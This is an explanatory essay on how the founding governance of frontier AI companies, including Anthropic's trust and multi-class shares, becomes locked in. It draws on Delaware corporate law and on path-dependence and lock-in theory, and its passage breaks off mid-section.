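# How the Founding Governance of Frontier AI Companies Becomes Locked In

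## Who legally controls an AI company

A frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI systems, is legally a fairly ordinary corporation with some unusual additions. Depending on the company, these may include a charity that controls the business, a trust that picks directors, or shares that give founders extra votes. Each alters the same basic division of powers among stockholders, directors and officers. Anthropic and OpenAI both incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies do, so the rules below are Delaware's. SpaceX, which now houses Elon Musk's AI business, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, but Texas law divides these powers in much the same way.

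### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders' main power is electing the board of directors, which they normally do every year under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Each share carries one vote unless the charter (the certificate of incorporation that founders file with the state to create the company) sets another number. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Stockholders also vote on a few large matters, including mergers, a sale of substantially all the company's assets, and changes to the charter. The board has to act first on these, so a majority of stockholders can block a merger but cannot force one that the directors oppose.

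Directors manage the company or oversee the people who do. A Delaware court has restated the standard view that the board is ultimately responsible for how the company is run. By default, each director has one vote, a majority of the board must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides.

The board normally appoints a company's officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) and can dismiss them, and even a majority stockholder cannot do so directly. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a dispute in which stockholders signed a document purporting to remove a chief executive. The court held it ineffective because only the board could hire and fire officers. In 2015, a Delaware court had struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. According to the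 law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Gorman v. Salamone*, a charter can expressly give stockholders that power, but a bylaw cannot.

Stockholders, but not fellow directors, can remove a director of a Delaware corporation. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule through a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. Two exceptions matter for AI companies. If the board is staggered, so that only some of the seats come up for election each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter waives that requirement. If one class of stock elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

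Someone who holds most of the votes and wants a new chief executive must first replace enough directors, then rely on the new ones to act. The power to replace directors also protects a founder who is both chief executive and majority voter, since any director who moves against the founder can expect to lose their seat. Boards get most of their information from the managers they supervise, although any director may inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the job. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports.

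### The documents, and who can read them

The charter must state the company's purpose and, if there is more than one class of stock, the number of shares in each class and their rights. The company files it with Delaware's Secretary of State, so anyone can obtain a copy.

Bylaws set a company's working rules, such as how meetings run and which officers it has. Under the Delaware Code, they may not contradict the charter. Stockholders can amend them without the board's agreement, and the charter may let the directors amend them too. A private company does not file its bylaws with the state, so outsiders rarely see them. A stockholder can demand to inspect them but must show a proper purpose.

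Stockholder agreements are contracts in which investors and founders may promise in writing to vote their shares in a particular way, for example to keep a founder on the board. Since 2024, Delaware has also let the company itself sign a contract that gives a stockholder a veto over specified decisions. The parties don't have to publish either kind of contract while the company is private, so someone who reads only the charter can badly misjudge who controls the company.

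When a trust holds shares, a trust agreement sets out who the trustees are, how they choose their successors and who may change the terms. This agreement is also private by default. Before Anthropic filed to list its shares, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details of its trust, and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. A stock market listing removes much of this secrecy, because federal securities rules require the company to describe its governance in a public prospectus and to file its charter and bylaws.

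### Forms that add a purpose or shift the votes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people the company materially affects. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable company of this type. The Delaware Code assigns no weights to what directors must balance, so a board has wide discretion. PBC status widens what a board may consider but does not change how directors are elected, so a founder with the power to choose the board keeps that power.

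A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit corporation that holds controlling rights over a for-profit one. OpenAI is the best-known case. Nobody has a claim on the profits of a typical Delaware nonprofit, and it has no stock, so there are no stockholders to elect or remove its board. Some nonprofits have separate voting members who do this, but in many the directors choose their own successors.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries. A purpose trust exists to pursue a stated aim, and Delaware recognises it even if no identifiable person benefits. If such a trust holds shares that elect directors, people with no financial stake in the company can choose its board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel on the trust, explain its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company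 picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees appoint later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

Multi-class shares are classes of stock with different voting rights. If founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million with one vote each, the founders own a tenth of the company but cast about 53% of the votes. The classes can also be more specialised. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in Anthropic's filing, only one of which was for sale.

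Concentrated voting power can also exempt a company listed on Nasdaq from most of the exchange's rules on independent directors, including the rule that they make up a majority of the board. The exemption is for a "controlled company", which Nasdaq (2009) defines as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. The company must disclose that it is using the exemption, and its independent directors must still meet separately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a controlled company.

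### Who can sue when a company ignores its purpose

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the public-benefit duties of a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is smaller. At a valuation of $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock before a listing and $2 million after it.

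A suit to enforce the balancing duty is hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve, and very few decisions are that bad. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI product may have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue the board for neglecting humanity's long-term interests. Stockholders can sue, but they are also the people most likely to gain financially when a board neglects the company's public purpose. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

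For a charitable nonprofit, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who does not need an ownership stake to act. This differs from the other legal forms, but enforcement still depends on the attorney general's priorities and resources.

The terms of a purpose trust normally appoint an "enforcer". The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025, confirms that those terms may give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. If there is no enforcer, the court can appoint one, but a person with only a general public interest in the trust's aim has no right to request this. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce Anthropic's trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public cannot.

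### A board with seven seats

A hypothetical company with seven directors shows how these rules combine. A trust holds a class of stock that elects four directors and has no other vote except where the law guarantees one. The founders hold a class that elects the other three and carries 55% of the votes on all other matters. Outside investors hold the remaining 45%. The chief executive is a founder and holds one of the three founder seats. The charter fixes the board at seven and otherwise leaves Delaware's default rules in place.

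In the first case, the board votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive. If directors follow the side that elected them, the motion passes four to three. The founders cannot use their 55% to block it, because stockholders do not vote on the matter and cannot remove the trust's four directors without cause. The dismissed chief executive keeps a seat on the board, since the other directors cannot take it away. However, the trustees do not vote on the dismissal themselves, and the directors they chose owe their duties to the company and are free to disagree with them. If the founders persuade one of the four, the chief executive stays.

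It matters that the charter sets the number of seats. If the bylaws had set it, the founders could have used their 55% to add two seats and elect two allies, turning their three-to-four minority into a five-to-four majority.

Neither the trust nor the founders can sell the company alone. The Delaware Code requires a merger to be approved by the board and then by a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and the rule is similar for a sale of substantially all the assets. If the trust's directors approve a deal, the founders can still defeat it with their 55%. If the founders want to sell, the trust's directors can reject the deal before it reaches the stockholders. A buyer could avoid the board vote by purchasing the founders' shares, if no agreement restricts their transfer, but would gain at most three board seats.

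A charter amendment follows the same two steps. If it would harm the rights of a particular class of stock, the Delaware Code also requires that class to approve it separately. If the founders propose to abolish the trust's four seats, they lose the board vote. If one of the trust's directors sides with them, they win the board vote and the general stockholder vote, but the trust can still block the amendment with its class vote. The founders have the same protection for their three seats. A change that harms neither class, such as a new company name, can pass without the trust's consent if the board agrees.

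The automatic class vote does not extend to mergers, even though a merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter, so a careful drafter gives the trust an express vote on mergers as well. Drafters can also deliberately weaken the default protections. According to Morley and colleagues, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

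### What has to be true for early governance to matter

Insider misuse occurs when a company's leaders or staff use its AI systems to gain power illegitimately, either by breaking the law or by evading checks such as elections, courts or the board. It would include a chief executive secretly using an unreleased model to swing an election, but not a company winning customers with a better model.

One might hope to reduce this danger by getting a company's governance right at the start. The case for putting effort there rests on four claims:

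1. Companies settle who can appoint, overrule and remove their leaders early, before many other people hold rights that they would have to give up.
2. These arrangements persist, even after the company's value and the power of its systems have grown enormously.
3. They bind insiders, so that the people with the legal right to stop a chief executive can actually do it when it counts.
4. Later moments, such as a public listing, a scandal or a new law, offer less leverage over the same people.

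"Early" is a loose term here, because a company can adopt even its most distinctive safeguard after its founding, while it is still private and its founders still have most of the influence. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 but did not create the trust's shares then. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the charter amendment that created them to the close of its Series C, a later funding round.

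A lasting governance arrangement is useful only if it also constrains the people who control the company. A founder's voting majority might last for decades without restraining anyone, and its durability would then make insider misuse harder to stop. Even if an arrangement lasts and constrains insiders, there could still be many later opportunities to change the company if courts, attorneys general or legislators can intervene from outside. Founding would then be one good opportunity among several, and the case for concentrating effort on it would be much weaker.

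## What lock-in, path dependence and critical junctures mean

The case for early action assumes that a company's first governance arrangements tend to last. Three terms from economics and political science describe how that could happen. Path dependence is a process in which early events narrow later options through self-reinforcing effects. Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement persists because changing it takes too much money or effort, or needs the consent of those who benefit from it. A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others. For example, a board structure can last for decades without being locked in if nobody has wanted to change it.

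### Path dependence and increasing returns

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including ones that happened largely by chance, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard layout. Typists learned it because most offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because most typists knew the layout, whether or not either group thought it was good.

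In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. He showed that random early events can lock an economy into one technology even if another would have served it better, and that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the result.

The mechanism in both cases is increasing returns: each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, brought this argument into political science and complained that people used "path dependence" too loosely, to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. Pierson reserves the term for processes with increasing returns, where switching to a once-plausible alternative becomes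 harder over time. Only this narrower sense gives a reason to act soon, because it implies that waiting makes change harder.

Pierson, drawing on Arthur, lists four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. A company's governance plausibly involves all four. Lawyers charge to design the structure, and directors learn to work within it. Later investors ask for terms that fit those earlier investors hold, and staff accept stock on the assumption that the structure will survive.

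### How early draws fix the contents of an urn

Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance rises to 2/3. If the first three balls are all red, which happens in a quarter of trials, the urn is then 80% red.

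The same run of luck has almost no effect later on. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, three more reds raise the red share from 50% to about 50.15%, whereas three reds at the start raise it from 50% to 80%. The expected final share always equals the current share, so early draws change the expected outcome much more than later ones. Each trial settles into a stable mix, but the mix could be almost anything. Someone who saw only a full urn that was 90% red might look for an advantage that red had over black, even though there was none.

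This urn usually ends up with a mixture of colours, but many social processes tip towards a single winner. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a more general version, in which the chance of adding a colour can depend on its current share in other ways. Arthur and two colleagues discovered this version independently in 1983. Suppose someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. If the urn is 60% red, the added ball will be red about 65% of the time. The leading colour's share therefore tends to grow until nearly every ball is that colour.

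### Where the urn misleads about a single company

The urn model leaves out differences in power and deliberate attempts to reach a particular outcome. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) argue that explanations based on small accidents hide the role of power. Arthur had imagined drivers on an island who settle by chance on one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe the choice often had little to do with drivers. The authorities in Paris imposed a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent. A few founders, investors and lawyers likewise choose a company's share classes deliberately, so it is useful to ask who had bargaining power and what they wanted.

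Companies are also easier to change than the urn. Nobody can take a ball out, but directors and stockholders who agree can amend a charter quickly. Pierson contrasts firms with political institutions on this point, noting that people with property rights over a firm can usually reorganise it as they like. A company becomes hard to change mainly when its founders split those rights, so that the people who want a change cannot make it alone.

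Pierson describes one kind of feedback that fits a company well. People with authority can rewrite the rules to give themselves more of it, and a small initial advantage can become a large one. This doesn't require luck or many adopters. For example, a founder with a majority of the votes can elect friendly directors, who can then propose new share terms that strengthen the founder's position.

The urn is a better model of a population of companies than of a single company. If many start-ups give their founders extra votes, investors get used to the terms, lawyers have documents ready, and the next start-up finds it easier to do the same. That could explain why a form of governance becomes common, but not why a particular company cannot get rid of it.

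Scholars also disagree about how much harm path dependence does. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the QWERTY story in a series of articles, which Lewin (2001) discusses in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. They also argued that avoidable mistakes are rare in markets, because investors can profit by backing the better option. Pierson accepts that this argument has some force for technologies, but replies that patents and venture capital do not let anyone capture the long-term gains from building better economic institutions. He adds that market-style correctives are weaker still in politics. David (1997) answered in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path-dependent processes differ widely in whether they lock in at all, and that the critics' categories were of limited use.

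Company governance falls between these cases, because someone can sometimes make money by fixing it. If a listed company with ordinary shares has a bad board, an investor can buy a majority of the stock, replace the directors and sell at a higher price. But the investor needs the founder's consent if the founder holds most of the votes.

### Why companies keep structures that cost them money

In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (1999), Bebchuk and Roe asked why rich countries with similar economies had very different patterns of corporate ownership. Most large American companies had dispersed stockholders, while 85% of the largest German firms had someone holding at least a quarter of the votes. Bebchuk and Roe gave two explanations.

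Structure-driven persistence is the direct effect of earlier ownership on later ownership, and it would occur even if two countries had identical laws. Some of it is reasonable. A company may have built its pay schemes and board procedures around dispersed ownership and would have to rebuild them if its ownership changed. Two structures may also be about equally good, so switching would waste money. A path-dependent structure can therefore be efficient, and the survival of founder control does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. But a structure can also survive because the people in control would lose by changing it, even though stockholders as a whole would gain.

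Rule-driven persistence works through the law. Managers who run companies with dispersed owners have the money and influence to lobby for laws against hostile takeovers, which protect dispersed ownership. Where controlling stockholders dominate, they can lobby for rules that let them take more from their companies, which gives them more reason to keep control. Bebchuk and Roe count court procedure and enforcement as part of the rules, because countries that condemn the same self-dealing can treat it very differently in practice.

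For a single AI company, structure-driven persistence matters first, because it begins when the founders issue shares. Rule-driven persistence takes longer and depends on the company becoming rich enough to influence lawmakers. Within the United States, a controller who dislikes one state's rules may be able to get different ones faster by reincorporating the company in another state, as SpaceX did in Texas. Such a move need not have other economic consequences.

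### When a controller blocks a change

Bebchuk and Roe's main example is a company with 100 shares. The original owner has sold 50 to the public and kept 50 as a controlling block. Under her control the company is worth $100, of which she gets $60 and the public stockholders get $40. She gets more than half because she has private benefits of control, which are gains from control that she does not share with other owners. If she gave up control by selling her block to many small investors, the company would be worth $110. But she would get only $55 for her half, so she keeps control and the company remains worth $100.

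If she still owned all 100 shares, she would sell them to dispersed investors for $110 and be better off. She faces the same choice in both cases but decides differently because of a sale she made years before, so the outcome is path-dependent.

The general condition takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that:

- *a* is the fraction of the company that the controller owns
- *V* is the amount a change would add to the value that all stockholders share in proportion to their holdings
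- *B* is the value of the private benefits that the controller would lose

The controller gains *a × V* as a stockholder and loses *B* as a controller. She refuses when *a × V* is less than *B*, that is, when *V* is less than *B/a*. In the example above, her 50 shares would be worth $40 at the public's price, so her private benefits, *B*, are $20. The change raises the value that stockholders share from $80 to $110, so *V* is $30. Her half of that is $15, which is less than $20, so she refuses.

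The gain to stockholders and controller together is *V − B*, so she blocks some worthwhile changes whenever *V* lies between *B* and *B/a*. The gap widens as her stake shrinks. (In a footnote to their working paper, Bebchuk and Roe give a version of this formula with one fraction upside down, which makes no difference at the 50% stake in their example.)

Now suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and can veto a change that would add 50 to its value, in any unit of money. The change would raise the value of the founder's stake by 5 but take away private benefits worth 8. The founder would be 3 worse off, and so vetoes it, and the other stockholders miss out on a gain of 45. The founder would benefit only if the change added more than 80.

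Multi-class shares make this kind of refusal more likely. A founder who needed 53% of the stock to hold 53% of the votes would receive 26.5 of the added 50, and so would give up benefits worth 8. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can hold the same voting power with 10% of the stock. That founder would receive only 5 of the added 50, and so would have both a reason to refuse and the votes to do it.

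In theory, the other stockholders could pay the founder to agree to the change, and any payment between 3 and 45 would leave everyone better off. But each small stockholder would benefit from the change whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to let others pay. The founder also can't easily buy everyone out at today's price and then make the change, because stockholders who see it coming will hold out for the higher price. A deal should be easier for a few large investors in a private company than for thousands of public stockholders, which is one reason to think that going public makes a governance structure harder to change.

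Competition may not eliminate an inefficient structure either. Bebchuk and Roe argue that a company with a somewhat inefficient structure can still sell good products, and that one funded by its own profits does not need investors' approval. An AI company that must keep raising money is more exposed to investors, but if they dislike its structure, it may just have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of cash.

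### What happens as the technology becomes more powerful

If a company becomes ten times as valuable and both *V* and *B* grow tenfold, the founder's decision stays the same. A more powerful technology makes refusal more likely only if the private benefits grow faster than the founder's share of the added value. In the table, the improvement stays at 50 while the private benefits grow.

| Private benefits the founder would lose | Stake at which the founder breaks even on a gain of 50 | Gain at which a founder with 10% breaks even |
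|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20 |
| 8 | 16% | 80 |
| 25 | 50% | 250 |
| 60 | None | 600 |

The private benefits of control may grow quickly at a frontier AI company. At an ordinary company, they include prestige, independence and opportunities to divert money. Control of very capable AI could also bring influence over governments and early access to systems that nobody else has, and other stockholders would share in neither. This is a conjecture, and control could also attract lawsuits and hostile regulation, which would make it less appealing.

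In the last row, even a sole owner would refuse. Under Bebchuk and Roe's accounting, which covers only people with a stake in the company, this refusal is efficient because the founder would lose more than all the stockholders would gain. If the founder values control because it offers a chance to misuse AI, the calculation should also include the harm to everyone else, which the founder's financial interest doesn't reflect.

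The inequality also suggests a way to loosen a locked-in structure without changing anyone's shares. Bebchuk and Roe note that a controller with no private benefits would accept any change that raised the company's value. Effective rules against using a company's AI for private ends would reduce *B*, which might make a founder less resistant to other reforms. They might also prevent some misuse directly.

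The same logic can protect a safeguard. Trustees who own no stock have an *a* of zero, so the prospect of a higher share price gives them no financial reason to give up their board seats. This helps only if the change requires their consent.

### Telling lock-in from inertia, entrenchment and drift

Suppose the trust in the earlier example still has the right to elect four of the board's seven directors ten years later. The right could have survived for several reasons, each with different implications for anyone who wants to change the company or keep it as it is.

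An arrangement may persist through inertia alone, because nobody has tried to change it, even though a change would be cheap and nobody would resist. Lock-in is tested when someone with a real interest in a change asks for it. A right that disappears after one meeting and a modest legal bill was never locked in. Even ten years of survival is weak evidence of lock-in if nobody has ever asked for a change.

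Lock-in requires an obstacle that stops people who want a change from making it. One can test for it by finding a serious proposal for change and identifying what stopped it, or would stop it. The obstacle may be cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* argues that keeping an old technology is a stable outcome unless the present value of the gain from a new one exceeds the cost of switching. In a company, the obstacle is often a person whose consent is necessary and who meets the blocking condition above.

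Entrenchment is the deliberate creation of such an obstacle. Pierson gives two reasons why designers of political institutions do this. They may fear that opponents will take over, and so create rules that even the designers themselves cannot easily reverse. Or they may gain from limiting their own power, as when a monarch gives parliament control over taxes so that subjects feel safe investing. An arrangement counts as entrenchment if its drafters made it harder to change than the default law would have, and there is evidence that they meant to. The trust's class vote on charter amendments does not count, because Delaware law provides it by default, whereas the drafters had to add an express veto over mergers.

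Entrenchment often produces lock-in, but either can occur without the other. A founder may write a supermajority requirement into the charter and later find that the supermajority is easy to assemble. The owner in Bebchuk and Roe's example bound her later self when she sold half her shares, though she did not set out to do so.

Under drift, the practice changes while the text stays the same, so an arrangement that is locked in on paper can still drift. Capoccia and Kelemen mention drift as one of several ways in which institutions can change gradually. In the example, the trust might still elect four directors but now routinely choose people the chief executive suggests. The test for drift is to compare the trustees' conduct at two dates under the same wording: whom they choose, what information they receive, and whether they ever refuse a request.

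### Recognising a critical juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. "Short" is relative to how long the effects last, so a decade could qualify if its consequences lasted a century. The period must also be critical for something specific, which can be as small as a single corporation. A stock market crash, for example, might be a critical juncture for a country's banking laws but not for one company's voting structure.

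A period is still a critical juncture if the old arrangement survived but other outcomes were possible, for example when a board nearly removes a founder and then backs down. Anyone who studies only the companies that changed will miss such cases and get a distorted idea of which decisions matter.

One objection is that people tend to identify junctures in hindsight, when it is easy to pick an early event and call it decisive. Capoccia and Kelemen propose reconstructing what the participants could have done instead. A good counterfactual changes as little history as possible, ideally by supposing that people had chosen an option they seriously considered and narrowly rejected. For a company, draft charters, rejected investment terms or board minutes might show what those options were. If every founder and investor wanted the same structure from the outset, signing the charter was not much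 of a juncture, however long the charter lasted.

They also suggest a rough score for comparing rival junctures:

*score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)*

Here *P₀* is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P₁* is its probability afterwards. *T₀* is the length of the juncture, and *T₁* is the time from its end until the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the first part of the formula, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking rather than something to calculate. It shows that the last decision before an outcome may be much less important than an earlier one.

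Capoccia and Kelemen's examples show that a founding may or may not be the critical juncture. The European Union's founding treaty of 1958 included a procedure for national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A junior German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee how far it would extend the court's power. Capoccia and Kelemen count the procedure's adoption as a critical juncture, but not the court's 1963 ruling that let individuals rely on European law in national courts or its 1964 ruling that gave European law priority over national law. The court had a steady supply of cases and a constant interest in ruling that way, so it might well have done so later anyway.

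In Germany, by contrast, they place a critical juncture in January 1933, long after the founding of the Weimar Republic. Drawing on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, they argue that about a dozen people had real choices that month, and that a military regime could plausibly have taken power instead of Hitler. The decisions made at the republic's founding had not removed those choices.

In the European example, the people who made the important decision did not recognise its importance, which shows how hard it can be to act early. The blocking condition can partly help identify such decisions in advance. A decision is more likely to be critical if it creates someone whose consent will later be necessary and who will have a reason to withhold it. Incorporating a company with one class of shares and a single owner does not create such a person, but issuing high-vote shares, giving a trust its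 own class of stock or selling half the company to the public can. Any of these may happen years after the founding.

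## What makes a company charter hard to change

A charter is easiest to change before anyone has paid for a share. Until then, the Delaware Code normally lets a majority of the directors rewrite it alone. After the first sale, stockholders must also agree, and the company can add its own obstacles.

The devices below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but the ranking depends on who wants the change. For example, a founder with 70% of the votes can meet a two-thirds requirement alone, while scattered investors may fail to reach it.

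### Majorities, supermajorities and class votes

By default, section 242 of the Delaware Code requires a majority of the outstanding stock to approve a charter amendment the board has proposed, so unvoted shares count against it. If holders of 80% of the votes take part, the amendment needs more than 62.5% of the votes cast.

The same default now applies to dropping PBC status. Until July 2020, section 363 required two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve a conversion to or from a PBC. Amendments that month cut the threshold to a majority in both directions, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) adds that the amendments abolished appraisal rights, which had let stockholders who opposed a conversion demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. In the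 earlier example of a seven-seat board, founders with 55% of the votes now need only the board's agreement to convert, whereas under the old rule they would also have needed about 12 more percentage points of the vote.

The new rule took effect immediately, so a PBC that had relied on the statute for its two-thirds threshold lost that protection. A company can still write a higher threshold into its own charter, and under Section 242 only the same supermajority can remove it. If a change requires two-thirds of all outstanding votes, anyone with just over a third can block it. Low turnout can also block a change, because at 80% turnout an amendment needs 83% of the votes cast.

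A supermajority rule can fail if its drafters overlook another route to the same result. In one Delaware case, a company wanted to become a Nevada corporation. Its charter required two-thirds of the votes to amend its provisions, but the statute on conversions required only a majority, and the chief executive controlled about 49%. The court held that the two-thirds rule did not cover the conversion, so the chief executive needed little support from other shareholders.

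A separate class vote can block an amendment however few votes the class has overall, but the Delaware courts read the default right to one narrowly in a case involving Fox, the media company. Fox's board had proposed an amendment to shield officers from damages for certain careless decisions, and only holders of voting shares approved it. Holders of non-voting shares objected that they had lost a right to sue. The state's Supreme Court ruled that they had no class vote because the right to sue was not a special right of their class. By the same reasoning, a trust whose special right is to elect directors probably gets no class vote on whether the company stops being a PBC, unless the charter gives it one.

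### Vetoes and staggered boards

Companies can also give a veto to a named party, such as an early investor, either in the charter or in a contract. *Stealth Governance* (2022) describes how venture-backed start-ups use shareholder agreements for this kind of private rule-making. In *Altering Rules*, Rauterberg and Sanga argue that the most important features of any such rule are whose consent is needed to change it and whom the change binds. A contractual veto can constrain every other stockholder, yet the parties to the contract can usually cancel it without the others' consent.

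Named-party rights often survive a stock market listing. *Governance Trends for Sponsor-Backed IPOs* (2026) reports a review by the law firm Freshfields of 86 companies that went public between 2021 and 2025 with a financial sponsor, typically a private equity firm. The sponsor could nominate or designate directors at 87% of the companies and designate a majority of the board at 77%.

A staggered board delays a change of control. If three of a company's nine directors face election each year, an investor who buys most of the votes wins three seats at the next annual meeting but has to wait another year for a majority. Meanwhile, the sitting directors can refuse to propose any charter amendment, including one that would end the staggering. A staggered board adds little for founders who already control the elections. *Post-IPO Governance Trends* (Jenkins, 2025) summarises a study by the law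 firm Cooley of more than 225 American companies that listed between 2017 and 2021. The study found staggered boards at 91% of companies without a controlling stockholder and 83% of those with one.

### Trusts and charities

A trust agreement can be harder to change than any charter term because stockholders have no automatic say in it. Its drafters can require amendments to have the consent of the trustees, the company, a group of stockholders or a court, or can try to prohibit them altogether. They can also give stockholders a way to amend it, as the drafters of Anthropic's trust agreement did.

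The trust agreement protects the trustees' authority over their shares, but the charter determines what rights those shares carry, so the trust can be weakened through whichever document is easier to change.

Charity law is the strongest device on the list, though a charity's own charter may be the easiest to amend. Section 242 lets the board of a Delaware nonprofit without members change the charter by a majority vote of all its directors. But the directors generally have to keep the charity's property devoted to charitable purposes, and the attorney general can enforce this duty. A charity can often sell a business if it receives a fair price, so the law protects the value of the charity's property better than its control over a particular company.

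Denmark has a longer record of this kind of ownership, with foundations controlling large companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation ownership in Denmark was unusually stable and that these companies replaced their managers less often than others did. Thomsen's wider research also links foundation ownership to longer company survival, though part of the difference could arise because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Danish authorities supervise the foundations and must approve changes to their charters, whereas no comparable regulator oversees a Delaware purpose trust. Lower management turnover may reflect patience or weak discipline, so these results are stronger evidence that such structures last than that they restrain executives.

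### How rarely listed companies change their terms

*The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) provides the most detailed figures on how long takeover defences persist. It follows 2,283 American companies that went public between 1997 and 2011, using their filings up to 2014. It tracks six defences that make it harder for an outsider to buy a company or replace its managers, including staggered boards and supermajority rules for charter amendments and mergers.

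Companies neither added nor removed a defence in 94.0% of the company-years studied. They added one in 4.7% and removed one in 1.3%, and 93.3% of the companies never removed any. At a steady removal rate of 1.3% a year, about 12% of companies would remove a defence within ten years.

This stability seems to have been expensive. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an extra defence was associated with a company value about $23 million higher at listing, but $41.5 million lower among companies that survived ten years. Defences were more likely to be removed where they cost more and where stockholders could organise more easily. This suggests lock-in as well as inertia, since some stockholders had reason to want change but could not easily coordinate.

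The figures have limits. Two of the six defences are not normally charter terms: "poison pills", which threaten to dilute a hostile bidder's stake, and "golden parachutes", which pay executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. The sample also excludes every company with more than one class of voting shares. A company's governance arrangements can also end without any amendment. About 150 companies in the sample removed a defence, while 1,038 were acquired, which usually ended their old arrangements altogether.

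Cooley (2025) found similar persistence in its study of more recent listings, which did include companies with multi-class shares. Of the companies still active, 88% had kept those share structures, even though 68% of the companies in the study had changed their chief executive or chief financial officer. The firm describes most governance structures as lasting "almost a decade", but the companies had been public for only four to eight years. The proportion of companies with supermajority rules fell from 91% at listing to 82%, according to Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025).

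The legal scholar Michael Klausner reviewed three decades of evidence in *Fact and fiction in corporate law and governance* and found little support for economists' earlier expectation that companies would fit their charters to their own needs and update them as those needs changed. Charters at listing contained almost no custom governance terms apart from staggered boards, and the evidence on later changes was mixed. Klausner's *The 'Corporate Contract' Today* (2016) went further and concluded that the predicted customisation and innovation happen neither at listing nor afterwards.

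*Corporation and Contract* (Hansmann 2006) argues that companies adopt the state's default rules, and leave the legislature to update them, because no workable amendment procedure can be trusted to keep custom terms suitable over a company's long life. The legislature made one such update when it changed section 363 in 2020. An AI company with a special trust or several classes of stock has written more of its own rules and has to revise them itself.

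### The cost of abandoning a founder's model

Founders also leave habits and expectations that aren't written in any charter. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of them no more than ten years old, to find out how long such habits and expectations last. Researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one now.

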